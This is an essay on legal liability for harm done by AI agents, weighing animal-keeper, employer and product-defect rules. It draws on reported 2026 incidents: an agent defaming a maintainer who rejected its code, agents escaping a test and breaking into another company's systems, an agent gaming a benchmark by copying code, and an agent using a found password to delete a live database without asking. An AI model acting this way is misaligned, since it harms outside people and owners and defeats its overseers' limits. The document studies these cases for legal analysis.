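A dog's owner cannot change its breed, but the owner of an AI agent largely decides how dangerous it is by giving or withholding passwords, money and access to the internet. The same model can therefore be much more dangerous in one business than in another. This difference between dogs and AI agents favours holding AI owners liable.

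### Three animal rules and one agent

If Rathbun wrote the article without its owner's direction, which Shambaugh considers the most likely explanation, whether the owner would have to pay depends heavily on which animal rule a court borrows. The animal cases are mostly about injured people, damaged property and dead livestock, so a court would first have to extend the rules to loss of reputation. Shambaugh would also have to identify the owner.

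If agents of this kind counted as wild animals, their owner would be liable regardless of what the owner knew or how careful the owner had been. Shambaugh could easily show that the agents were unfamiliar. OpenClaw, the software that ran Rathbun, had come out only about two weeks earlier, Shambaugh wrote at the time. Showing that they were dangerous enough would be harder, and Weinstock rates the danger in this case as relatively low. An American court would also ask whether the harm came from the tendency that made this class of agents dangerous. If people fear such agents because they delete files and steal money, harm from a defamatory article might not qualify.

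If the agent counted as a domestic animal, Shambaugh would have to prove that its owner knew of an abnormal tendency to attack people. Rathbun had no known history of such attacks, and Shambaugh believes no agent had made one before. But the owner could have known of the tendency without an earlier attack, so it matters who wrote the file describing the agent's personality. Shambaugh considers two possibilities.

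In one scenario, the owner wrote the file largely as published. It includes the line "Your a scientific programming God!", whose spelling suggests a human author. The owner would then have known the agent's temperament because they chose it, though an instruction to have strong opinions does not amount to a known tendency to research strangers and defame them. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file itself, perhaps influenced by its time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The file instructed the agent to tell its user about any change, but the owner claims not to know when two of the more combative lines appeared. If that is true, Shambaugh would probably lose.

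The owner's position changed once the article was out. When the agent reported the criticism it was getting, the owner replied only "you should act more professional" and left it running. The agent attacked nobody else, but if it had, the owner could not have pleaded ignorance.

Under the test in *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, the case about the frightened horses, Shambaugh would instead have to show that the damage was reasonably to be expected or likely to be severe. He could probably also meet the requirement about the source of the danger. If agents of this kind often retaliate against people who reject their work, the danger comes from a characteristic that appears in particular circumstances, like panic in horses. If they rarely do, this agent was abnormal for its kind, which also satisfies the requirement. He would have more difficulty with the last requirement, that the keeper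 knew of the characteristic, because hardly anyone in early February 2026 knew that such agents might retaliate. The owner would probably not be liable, much like the farmer whose cow unexpectedly jumped a cattle grid.

The rules differ most over later owners. Somebody who has read about Shambaugh might run a similar agent, which always behaves well until it attacks another maintainer. If by then there were good evidence that such agents commonly do this when people reject their work, the common law would excuse the owner, as it excuses the owner of a cat that kills birds. Under *Mirvahedy*, the owner would be liable because the owner knew of this habit.

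| Rule | Rathbun's owner, first attack | Rathbun's owner, if it attacked again | A later, well-informed owner, first attack of a kind common among such agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Liable if such agents count as wild | Liable if such agents count as wild | Liable if such agents count as wild |
| Known propensity | Not liable, unless the owner knew its temper | Liable if the behaviour is unusual for such agents | Not liable |
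| *Mirvahedy* | Probably not liable, for lack of knowledge | Liable if the damage was likely, or likely to be severe | Liable if the damage was likely, or likely to be severe |

Lior argues that dividing AI systems into wild and domestic adds nothing, because the rule for either category would most likely lead to strict liability. That is roughly true once an owner knows of the danger, but the choice of rule may decide whether anyone has to pay the first victim of a new kind of behaviour.

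### An animal has no maker to sue

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio object that robots, unlike animals, have manufacturers. In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), which Danaher discusses, they argue that people create robots entirely, know their circuitry completely and write their software. Even a machine that learns depends on human designers and trainers, whereas an animal's owner trains a creature that already exists. Johnson and Verdicchio agree that somebody should be liable for a robot, but because it is a manufactured product with some unpredictability, not because it is like an animal.

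Danaher replies that the line between natural and artificial is less clear than this. People have bred domestic animals selectively for many generations, and engineers build robots from parts, software and techniques that they did not invent. He also doubts that anyone fully understands how a robot works, or that such understanding would make a person responsible for what it does. Scientists have mapped the nerve circuits of a small worm, *C. elegans*, without becoming responsible for its behaviour.

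This is a good reply to the claim of complete knowledge, which is plainly wrong about today's language models, but it does not rule out the manufacturer's liability. A developer chooses the tasks and scores that shape a model's tendencies, and can change them, whereas nobody chose to make horses afraid of noises. The instinct argument depends on these tendencies coming from training rather than from the owner's orders, which is at least as good a reason to sue whoever did the training.

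A defender of the argument can answer that the developer's possible liability does not excuse the owner. The owner could compensate the victim and then try to recover the money from the developer. That may be a sensible way to get victims paid, but it leaves open who should bear the cost in the end.

Shrestha would have courts settle this case by case. If the harm came from the system's own judgment, and not from the manufacturer's design or a user's modification, the court would weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the decision. This would again allow the developer to be held liable, but it would make outcomes less certain. In Shambaugh's case, liability might well depend on who wrote the personality file, which only the owner can know.

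Another difference that counts against owners is that controlling a machine may not be cruel. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes he had implanted in its brain. Danaher suggests that cruelty is the main reason the law does not require farmers to control their animals this way. He does not rule out that robots could have moral status. But if an AI agent has none, this objection does not apply, and the law can require its owner to monitor it constantly, keep a complete record of its actions and have a reliable way to shut it down.

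### Whose first bite, and what species?

The "one bite" rule assumes a single animal with its own history. Thousands of owners may run copies of one model, and a tendency that shows up in one copy is probably present in the others. When one owner's agent attacks somebody, it is unclear whether the other owners have had notice of the tendency. Treating them as warned would be harsh on a shopkeeper who does not follow news about AI. But if only the owner whose agent attacked counts as warned, each of the others would escape liability for their own agent's first attack, and many victims could go without compensation for the same fault.

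*Mirvahedy* partly solves this, because a keeper's general knowledge of the species counts. But it favours owners who know little, as Lord Scott complained about novice horse-keepers. The developer is more likely than any one owner to know of earlier incidents, since it hears from many customers and may have seen the behaviour in its own tests. A rule based on knowledge therefore supports holding the developer liable, but the comparison with a keeper tends to leave the developer out. Requiring developers to pass on reports of dangerous behaviour would help, because an owner who had received a warning could hardly claim ignorance. It would help less with an owner like Rathbun's, who switched between several companies' models.

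It is also unclear what an AI system's species would be. Experts can testify about horses because horses panic today much as they did when Parliament passed the *Animals Act* in 1971. But developers update their models frequently, and even an unchanged model behaves differently with different instructions and tools. Rathbun ran on several models and had a personality file that it could rewrite. A court would have to decide whether its species was the model, the OpenClaw software or this particular combination of the two, and what counts as normal behaviour might differ for each.

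The best reply to this is that AI behaviour can be tested in a way that animal behaviour cannot. A tester can reject the same agent's code a thousand times and count the attacks, but nobody can frighten a horse in exactly the same way a thousand times. The test requires somebody to have kept the right versions of the model and its instructions. In this case, the only activity logs available to Shambaugh were of the agent's actions on GitHub, the website where it submitted its code, and he accepts that the owner may have invented the personality file.

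### When the comparison helps the defendant

Owners can use the comparison too, because a keeper is sometimes not liable for harm an animal does by instinct. If a claimant's lawyer compared the agent to a tiger, the owner's lawyer would reply that it is more like the cat that killed the neighbour's pigeons.

Under *Mirvahedy*, strict liability does not cover a dangerous characteristic that all animals of a species have all the time, such as the weight of Lord Nicholls's stumbling cow. This gap may matter more for AI than for animals. All language models tend to state falsehoods fluently, and arguably this is a characteristic of the same kind. Farrar reports that New York City's chatbot told business owners they could fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. On this reading, the city would not be strictly liable for that advice, but the owner of an agent that became vindictive only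 when people rejected its work might be. That would be an odd result, because false statements are the more familiar risk.

Supporters of the instinct argument can avoid this result by borrowing the wild-animal rule, or the French rule, under which natural behaviour is no excuse. But they cannot justify that choice by calling the behaviour instinctive, because the cat's behaviour was instinctive too. They have to argue instead that it is fair for whoever runs a risky system for their own benefit to pay for the harm it causes, and "instinct" adds very little to that argument. Lior mentions a common complaint that using legal analogies can be like drawing a target around an arrow that has already landed. This is a fair criticism of anyone who compares an AI system to the tiger rather than the cat because they already want the owner to pay.

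The fairness argument also applies to developers, who choose to supply these systems and profit from them. If courts held only keepers liable, a developer could sell a badly trained model, leave its customers to pay for the damage, and have less reason to train the next one better. Many customers could not inspect the model or afford the compensation.

A court that took the comparison seriously might treat the developer of a hosted model as a keeper as well, because English law allows an animal to have more than one keeper and possession can be enough. The model stays on the developer's computers, much as a riding school keeps the horses it hires out by the hour. This argument would not work for a model that people download and run themselves, because the developer no longer possesses that copy. The French rule could also favour developers, since handing an animal over for someone else to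 use may transfer the liability.

Lior also objects to comparing AI systems with animals. She argues that all AI systems are domesticated in a technical sense, because people program, train and guide them to do some task. She considers any division into wild and tame arbitrary, since nobody can fully see how the systems reach their decisions. She adds that animals are unpredictable because they have their own needs and desires, whereas people create AI systems to serve human purposes. She denies that AI systems are truly independent, because users, manufacturers and even hackers can control them. She suspects that the comparison is popular because people become attached to machines.

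Some of these objections are weaker than others. People also breed sheepdogs and dairy cows for human purposes, and OpenAI's agents escaped from their test, which is evidence that control can fail even at a leading developer. Her point about classification is stronger, and it is supported by how hard it is to place Rathbun on Weinstock's scale.

Lior rejects the comparison but favours strict liability, which is much the same result as the wild-animal rule. Interviewed by Douglas in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, she used an escaped tiger to explain strict liability and acknowledged that her position is not popular at present. She bases it on a comparison between the AI system and an employee, who acts for another person's purposes and whose wrongs that person must answer for.

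## The view that an owner answers as an employer does

Lior's comparison of an AI system to an employee relies on vicarious liability. Suppose a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist. The cyclist can sue the driver, but will usually prefer to sue the delivery company, which has more money and probably insurance. The cyclist has to prove that the driver was the company's employee and committed a tort within the scope of her employment, but not that the company hired, trained or supervised her badly.

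The usual justification is that a business that profits from other people's work should bear the risks of that work. An employer can also buy insurance, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to choose and supervise its staff carefully. These reasons apply at least as well to a business that hands work to an AI agent. The difficulties are deciding what falls within the scope of employment and identifying a tort.

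### Detours, frolics and disobedience

The best-known statement about scope comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which a servant driving his master's cart knocked a man down in a London street. The judge, Parke B, told the jury that the master would be liable if the servant had merely made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own". The jury found for the injured man.

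The modern test in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Lior quotes, puts an act outside the scope of employment if it is part of "an independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. English courts now ask how closely the wrong was connected with the employee's work. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor at the supermarket published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against it.

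Many cases are less clear. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* gives the example of a man hired to move furniture who stops to buy packing tape for the job and a lottery ticket for himself, and hits a car during the stop. Whether his employer must pay depends on the details.

Disobedience alone does not amount to a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival company's bus. His employer had given its drivers printed instructions not to do this, but was still liable because he was trying to further its business. If a written prohibition were enough, any employer could avoid liability by issuing one.

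If an AI agent is like an employee, its owner can't escape liability just by showing that the agent broke an instruction. Liability depends on whether the agent was doing the owner's task badly, like the bus driver, or had abandoned it, like the auditor.

### An employee with no private life

Lior argues that an AI system cannot go on a frolic. A human employee has a private life as well as a working life directed by the employer, but in her view an AI system has only a working life, which lasts as long as it is switched on. It has no interests of its own to put before its owner's. The danger she sees is "excessive loyalty", where the system may take bizarre or extreme measures to finish its task and harm someone in the process. She concludes that everything it does falls within the scope of its owner's liability.

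This describes two of the 2026 incidents well. OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to their test, and the PocketOS agent was trying to get past a password problem in its assigned job. The agents' conduct was forbidden, as in *Limpus*, but they were still attempting their tasks.

The case of MJ Rathbun is harder to fit into this view. The agent's owner wanted it to fix scientific software and blog about the work, but it published an article accusing a maintainer of prejudice, which did not fix any software. The article might have been an attempt to get the agent's rejected code accepted, in which case the agent was still doing its job, or it might have been retaliation. With a human employee, a court would look for evidence of spite. An agent's messages may sound spiteful, but it is unclear what a court could infer from them about its purpose.

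Training can also give a system aims that its owner does not share. The agent that was meant to recreate a program, but copied the existing one into its submission, got a high score without doing what OpenAI wanted. It was more like a salesman who invents orders to collect a bonus than an overzealous employee. Lior was writing in 2020, when most AI systems did one kind of job, and her generalisation is less likely to hold for agents that developers train to score well on many tasks.

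### HAL and the end of agency

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He accepts that when people evidently have a part in a machine's decisions, the machine is their agent or instrument and they can be liable for what it does. He doubts that this holds for fully autonomous machines, such as HAL, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He argues that an agent who goes off on a frolic and defies the principal's instructions is no longer an agent in any conventional legal sense, so by deciding to harm people, HAL had at least arguably stopped being anybody's agent.

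This argument puts too much weight on defiance. The driver in *Limpus* defied his instructions, and his employer was still liable. Vladeck also treats "frolic and detour" as a single idea, although an employer is usually liable for a detour and not for a frolic. HAL is a doubtful example too. As *Machines Without Principals* recounts the plot, HAL tells the surviving astronaut that the plan to shut it down jeopardises the mission. If HAL killed the crew to protect the mission, it was doing its job, however monstrously, and it was on a frolic only if it killed them to save itself. The film supports both readings, since HAL also pleads for its life. A court reading a real agent's logs could face the same uncertainty.

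If a machine is nobody's agent, the law can still make somebody compensate victims on another basis, and Vladeck considers strict liability the most stable one. But an owner's lawyer could borrow his argument that the machine is nobody's agent and leave out his support for strict liability.

### Tool use, joint planning and drift

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to turn the disagreement into a question a court could decide from records. He starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together, which requires that their plans fit together, that each person responds to what the other does, and that both know they are acting together. Yao does not think that AI systems do any of this in the full sense. But they imitate it well enough that users trust them as they would a colleague, and harm follows when the imitation fails.

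He distinguishes three kinds of interaction and divides joint planning according to whether the person or the system sets the direction.

| Interaction | Yao's example | Human comparison | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Using a calculator or text editor | None needed | The maker, if the tool is defective or lacks a necessary warning |
| Joint planning, where the person sets the goal | An agent that bought a sponsorship when its user wanted meetings | A client and an independent contractor | The developer or supplier, if it failed to limit the agent; the user, if they controlled or approved the method |
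| Joint planning, where the person follows the system's advice | Lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had invented | A professional relying on a consultant | The developer, if the system concealed its uncertainty; the professional, if they ignored clear warnings |
| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm unprompted | An employee on a frolic | The developer, for a defective design |

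The sponsorship example comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he could not pay that fee, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao does not count this as drift, because the sponsorship was a way of getting Heyneman to Davos, though not one he had authorised.

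To classify a harmful step, a court would ask four questions about the agent's logs. Had a person set an overall goal? Did a chain of smaller goals or commands connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions? And did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without asking for confirmation? The case is joint planning if the chain is intact, even if nobody authorised the method, and drift if the agent substituted a new goal.

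The PocketOS deletion is not drift under Yao's four questions, although it looks like it. His general description of drift includes an agent that acts without checking with its user, and this one deleted live data without asking anybody. But PocketOS had set a goal, and the agent searched for a password and deleted the volume to overcome an obstacle to that goal. The agent should have asked first, because the deletion was irreversible as Railway's system then worked. Yao says, however, that a high-risk step does not by itself decide the category.

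The question about permissions is the hardest. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. The password did allow the deletion, but it is less clear that PocketOS had given the agent this password, which the agent found in an unrelated file. An employee who finds the key to a safe does not have permission to open it just because they found the key. Even so, the deletion was a bad way of doing the assigned job, so the case is probably joint planning.

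The classification matters more to the developer than to the owner. Suppose a car rental firm that lost bookings sued PocketOS. If the deletion was drift, Yao would excuse PocketOS and hold the developer strictly liable. If it was joint planning, PocketOS would resemble a client of an independent contractor, who is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. PocketOS would then be liable only if it had controlled or knowingly approved the method, though its own carelessness with the password could support a separate negligence claim. Under Lior's rule, PocketOS would be liable in either case.

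Lior has the better comparison. An independent contractor typically runs a separate business, with its own tools and insurance, and the client has little right to direct the details of the work. An AI agent has no business or insurance. Its owner can usually require it to ask before each command and can stop it halfway through. Most owners prefer not to watch that closely, but American law treats someone as an employer if they have the right to control how the work is done, even if they don't use it.

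Yao relies on logs, but the company that keeps them may also be the defendant. He proposes that courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if records are missing or incomplete. That rule would be awkward for Rathbun's owner, who could not explain when some of the agent's more combative instructions had appeared.

### Which master must answer?

The Latin name for an employer's vicarious liability, *respondeat superior*, means "let the master answer". Several people may qualify as an AI agent's master. Lior considers whether a court should choose the person who gave the system the task or the person best able to monitor, supervise and guide it. She prefers the second, because that person can do the most to prevent harm.

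For a small business using a hosted model, however, the second method may point to the developer. The business chose the task, but the developer trained the model and can alter or withdraw it. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers keep extensive influence over an agent even while it supposedly acts for its user, and that agency law has no adequate way to deal with them. Lior allows for more than one principal. She would treat a company that chose a hiring algorithm's criteria as the sole principal, but she sees a better case for sharing responsibility if the designer built the criteria in. Few owners had any say in how a general-purpose model was trained, so her reasoning would often make developers share liability, even though the comparison with an employer seems at first to be about owners.

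### A wrong with no wrongdoer

The most serious problem for the employment model is that an AI system cannot commit a tort. The delivery company pays because its driver breached a duty of care to the cyclist, but an AI system owes no one such a duty.

Lior acknowledges that the owner of an AI system would technically be "primarily liable" rather than vicariously liable. She thinks this makes no difference to the victim, though it may affect the owner's insurance and ability to recover the money from someone else. She also denies that a claimant needs to identify a wrongdoer apart from the owner. But she quotes an American decision, *Convit v. Wilson* (2009), which states the traditional rule that "the master's liability is limited to that of the servant", so the master isn't liable if the servant isn't.

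The difference can matter to victims too. If a careful driver hits a child who has run into the road, her employer owes nothing, because the driver did nothing wrong. Vicarious liability is strict only in the sense that the employer need not be at fault. If the law made an owner pay for any harm an AI system caused, even when the system's driving was faultless, the owner of an AI-driven van would be liable where the owner of a human-driven van would not. There may be good reasons for such a rule, but the comparison with employment does not justify it.

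A court or legislature could repair the model by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a tort. The question is fairly easy to answer for PocketOS, since a human engineer who deleted a storage volume without checking what it held would have been careless. It is harder where an AI system does work no person could do, or makes a mistake no person would make, because somebody would have to decide how careful an AI system ought to be. Torts that depend on intention are also a problem, because it is unclear whose intention would count.

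The best reason to make the repair is that businesses could otherwise reduce their liability by replacing people with software. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that AI agents are the agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. He observes that a company would be liable for inaccuracies written by human writers it hired, and that excusing it when it uses AI would reward it for switching. This argument supports applying the same rule to AI as to human staff, but not a harsher one.

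Another approach avoids the problem by treating the company that supplies the software, not the software itself, as the agent. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) applies the common law of agency to a discrimination lawsuit against Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. Chang distinguishes a company that takes a substantive part in the decision, as he thinks Workday does, from one that only provides a tool, such as a database that doesn't score anybody. A company can owe legal duties and break them, so an agent of this kind can commit a wrong. But this approach works only if the supplier itself did something wrong, and a business that only rents a model may not have made the developer its agent.

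### "As if the company itself took those actions"

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, published on an online forum soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, goes further than Lior's proposal. Anyone who deploys a model would be liable for its actions as if they were their own. The rule would cover criminal as well as civil liability, and where a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The author thinks giving one party full responsibility would make it invest in preventing harm instead of in procedures that protect it from blame.

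"Deploys" has an unusual meaning here. The deployer is Anthropic when it runs Claude on Google's hardware, or a private individual who runs a downloaded DeepSeek model at home or on rented computers. A customer who uses Claude through Anthropic's service is not the deployer. If the customer makes an innocent request and Claude commits a crime in carrying it out, the author would hold Anthropic responsible. For hosted models, the proposal therefore mostly makes developers liable.

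Several readers objected to the criminal liability. One compared the situation to a dog bite, where the owner might reasonably pay the medical bills but should not be treated as having bitten the victim on purpose. Another pointed out that prosecutors seldom charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee, so treating an AI system like an employee would rarely lead to the prosecutions the author wants. The author replied that companies would usually face fines and that prosecutors would probably act against a regular pattern of crimes. Critics also asked for a case in which civil claims and existing criminal law would deter too little and the new rule would help. The author replied that existing law is unclear. That is a reason to clarify the law, but not necessarily to add criminal liability.

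Another objection, from one reader, was that an AI system is a machine. If a parked delivery truck rolls down a hill and kills someone, the company is not automatically liable. Liability depends on whether the driver left the brake off or the company neglected repairs. The author answered that a tractor set to plant seeds does not break into the neighbour's shed to steal some. This is a fair reply to the claim that agents are ordinary machines, but it does not show that they are employees. The same reader warned that a rule based on the AI's intent could backfire, because a jury that thought machines had no intentions would never find the company liable.

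Readers disagreed about the effect on models that anyone can download. One expected developers to avoid unlimited liability by letting customers run the models themselves, which would make the riskiest systems more widely available. The author expected customers to prefer a hosted model, so that its developer would bear the risk. Both effects are plausible, and their relative strength would depend on how much the developer charged for bearing that risk. Another worry was frivolous lawsuits, such as a claim against a chatbot's developer by someone whose home-made deck had collapsed. The proposal should limit such claims, because a private person who gave the same advice would often not be liable.

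### The plea that the AI acted by itself

Courts have so far been unreceptive to defendants who blame the AI, but they have not needed vicarious liability to reject the excuse. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to compensate him.

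The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had taken too little care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. Because the wrong was the airline's own, the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can commit a tort. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who relied on a company's statements about its own prices, which is different from an agent breaking into a stranger's computers.

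A German court went further in LG München I (2026), a case about the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries linked a publishing house and a subsidiary to fraud and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other businesses. Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information and was liable only if it failed to act after learning of an obvious violation. On 28 May the court ruled that the summaries were Google's own content and barred it from repeating most of the disputed statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

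According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries used their own words and included claims found in none of the sources. It added that treating the summaries like search results would leave victims of false claims without a remedy. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, emphasises that Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so it had to answer for what they produced. On that reasoning, it does not matter whether anyone at Google wanted the false statements.

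The ruling is an interim injunction, not an award of compensation. Xpert.Digital (2026) reported in June that Google intended to appeal. Vetrugno describes similar reasoning by courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. But Google was both developer and owner of its system, so the Munich ruling does not help divide liability between a developer and a separate owner.

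Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which the bill AB 316 created, bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They keep their other defences and may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A defendant can therefore often take the facts that would have supported the barred argument and use them to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do.

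The section's effect on the frolic exception is uncertain. An owner who argues that an agent had abandoned its task seems to be making the forbidden argument in other words. But the claimant has to prove scope of employment, so the owner could reply that this is not a defence. The section has been in force for less than a year, and courts have had little time to consider such questions. A claimant may never reach this question, because the section does not make an AI system an employee or create the missing tort.

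Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, rejects the comparison with employees. Brinsa reports that at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson sees such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused. Ferguson argued that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that where companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, the audit trails showed it doing what it had been told.

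That last claim does not fit the incidents of 2026 very well, since neither OpenAI nor PocketOS had told its agents to do what they did. It is more accurate if Ferguson means that people gave these systems their tasks and the access they used. His remarks are not law, and private victims cannot sue under the consumer protection statute that his agency enforces.

He also does not think that a supplier should be liable for everything its product makes possible. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the agency acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the supplier of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the tool to break the law. The agency set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. That case concerned customers who might misuse a tool that worked as intended.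 When a tool does serious damage that its user did not ask for, the more natural complaint is that the tool is defective.

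## The view that the maker answers for a defective product

If a car's brakes fail without warning and the car hits a cyclist, a driver who had it serviced on time has done nothing wrong, and the cyclist's better claim is against the manufacturer. Some people who oppose holding the owner of an AI system liable apply the same reasoning to behaviour outside the guardrails. They argue that the developer designed and advertised the guardrails, and the owner relied on them without being able to inspect them. If the system does what the guardrails should have prevented, they take that as evidence of a defect and think the developer should pay.

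US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has expressed support for this view. He told Congress in September 2026 that AI would be safest if the companies behind it were "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The argument is strongest when the guardrail that failed was the developer's. Owners also set some guardrails, by writing instructions and granting permissions. If an agent does damage with a password that its owner failed to secure, the damage is weaker evidence against the developer. A defect also doesn't excuse a careless owner. A cyclist hit by a defective car can sue both the manufacturer and the driver who ignored a warning light. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards.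 He is advising companies that deploy these systems, so a jury might hold the same failure against the owner.

A failure also doesn't always mean the product was defective. People fall off well-made ladders, so the law needs a way to decide which accidents the manufacturer must pay for.

### The American tests

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which has a separate test for each kind of defect.

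A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. The usual example is a bottle with a crack that others from the same factory do not have. Claimants would like to use this category for AI because care is no defence. They could argue that the developer intended its agent to protect data, so an agent that destroys data has departed from its design. The developer would reply that every customer uses the same model and that this customer got exactly what the developer meant to supply. The developer probably has the better argument, since every copy has the same tendency to misbehave.

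A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant has to propose the alternative, usually through an expert witness. The court then weighs the harm the alternative would have prevented against its cost and any loss of usefulness.

Some states use an older test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California lets claimants use either this test or a comparison of risks and benefits, but its Supreme Court has confined the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Few people have much everyday experience of AI agents. Under this test, developers would also become harder to sue if agents became notorious for deleting files, because consumers would come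 to expect it.

A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to warn of a foreseeable risk. The claimant must show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if the user already knew that AI agents make mistakes. Warnings are even less help to outside victims such as Scott Shambaugh, who could not have avoided the agent's attack on him by reading a warning on software that somebody else was using.

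A claimant who cannot identify a specific defect may still win. Under the *Restatement*, a court may infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of other causes. If a new television catches fire while nobody is near it, the buyer doesn't have to find the faulty component. This rule comes closest to the claim that behaviour outside the guardrails is itself evidence of a defect.

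The word "ordinarily" is hard to apply to AI models. A properly made television does not catch fire, but a model that is as safe as anyone can currently make it may still occasionally disobey an instruction. A developer would argue that such an incident reflects the limits of the technology, not a defect in its product. This argument is more persuasive when an agent finds an ingenious way around a restriction during a very difficult task than when it breaks a simple rule during a routine one.

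### A forced confirmation in the PocketOS case

Suppose PocketOS sued Cursor, which made the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. PocketOS might propose a forced confirmation as its safer alternative, so that the agent could not run a command that destroys data until a person approved it. This is a good choice for a claimant because the confirmation would be ordinary software, separate from the model, so it would stop the agent even if the model had ignored every instruction.

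Cursor might first argue that its software could not have recognised the command. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent sent Railway, the hosting company, a request called "volumeDelete" rather than a familiar command for deleting files. A filter for the word "delete" would have caught this request, but other services use other names, and a filter broad enough to catch them all would interrupt a lot of harmless work. Cursor could also argue that Railway was better placed to require confirmation, since Railway had written the request and determined what it did.

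The court would also need to know how PocketOS had set up the agent. If Cursor already offered a confirmation step and PocketOS had switched it off, PocketOS would have to argue that Cursor should not have let users do so. That argument is harder to win, because professional users often want an agent to work unattended.

Even a working confirmation might not have saved the data. In its written explanation, the agent said it had guessed instead of checking. A person who saw only a request to delete a numbered volume might have guessed too, especially after approving dozens of harmless requests that day. The confirmation would have helped only if someone had read it and it had made clear that the volume held live data.

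Some invented figures show how a court might weigh these facts. Suppose Cursor's customers have their agents run 10,000 destructive commands a month, and confirming each one takes a person a minute. At $100 an hour, the confirmations cost about $16,700 a month. Suppose also that one of those commands would wipe a live database and cost its owner $50,000. The confirmations are worth the money if people catch more than a third of such mistakes. If people approve nearly everything without reading it, the confirmations cost more than they save, and a court could find the design reasonable without them. The most useful evidence would therefore be Cursor's records of how often its agents issue such commands and how often users refuse them.

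PocketOS might find it easier to prove a safer alternative against Railway, which now delays such deletions so that customers can reverse them. American federal courts do not let a claimant use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, though they may admit such evidence if the defendant disputes that the improvement was feasible. But Railway's website already had this delay before the incident, so PocketOS could cite that instead. A delay also works without anybody having to read a message at the right moment. Railway's best defense might be that it sells a hosting service and not a product.

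### When one run in thousands goes wrong

If the claimant's proposed alternative is better training instead of a confirmation, causation becomes a question of probability. Suppose a model wrongly deletes data in one run in 1,000, and better training would have reduced this to one in 4,000. The training would have prevented three in four deletions, so a claimant can argue that it would probably have prevented theirs. If the training would have reduced the rate only to one in 1,500, it would have prevented one in three, and the claimant would probably lose the case. Unless something else distinguishes one run from another, the alternative has to cut the rate by more than half. The developer may be the only party that has measured these rates.

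It is also unclear how rare a failure must be for the design to count as reasonably safe. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a debate over whether to define defects by average performance, inherent risk or user control. Judging by average performance would favour a developer whose agents delete fewer databases than human engineers do. That seems fair to the developer, but it does not help an owner whose database a human engineer would never have deleted.

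In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) think it is often impossible to separate a person's contribution to an outcome from the machine's. They would replace the search for causes with strict liability for businesses or no-fault schemes for whole sectors. Claimants would no longer have to prove some difficult points, but the change would largely abandon the idea that the developer pays because its product was defective.

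### Whether software is a product

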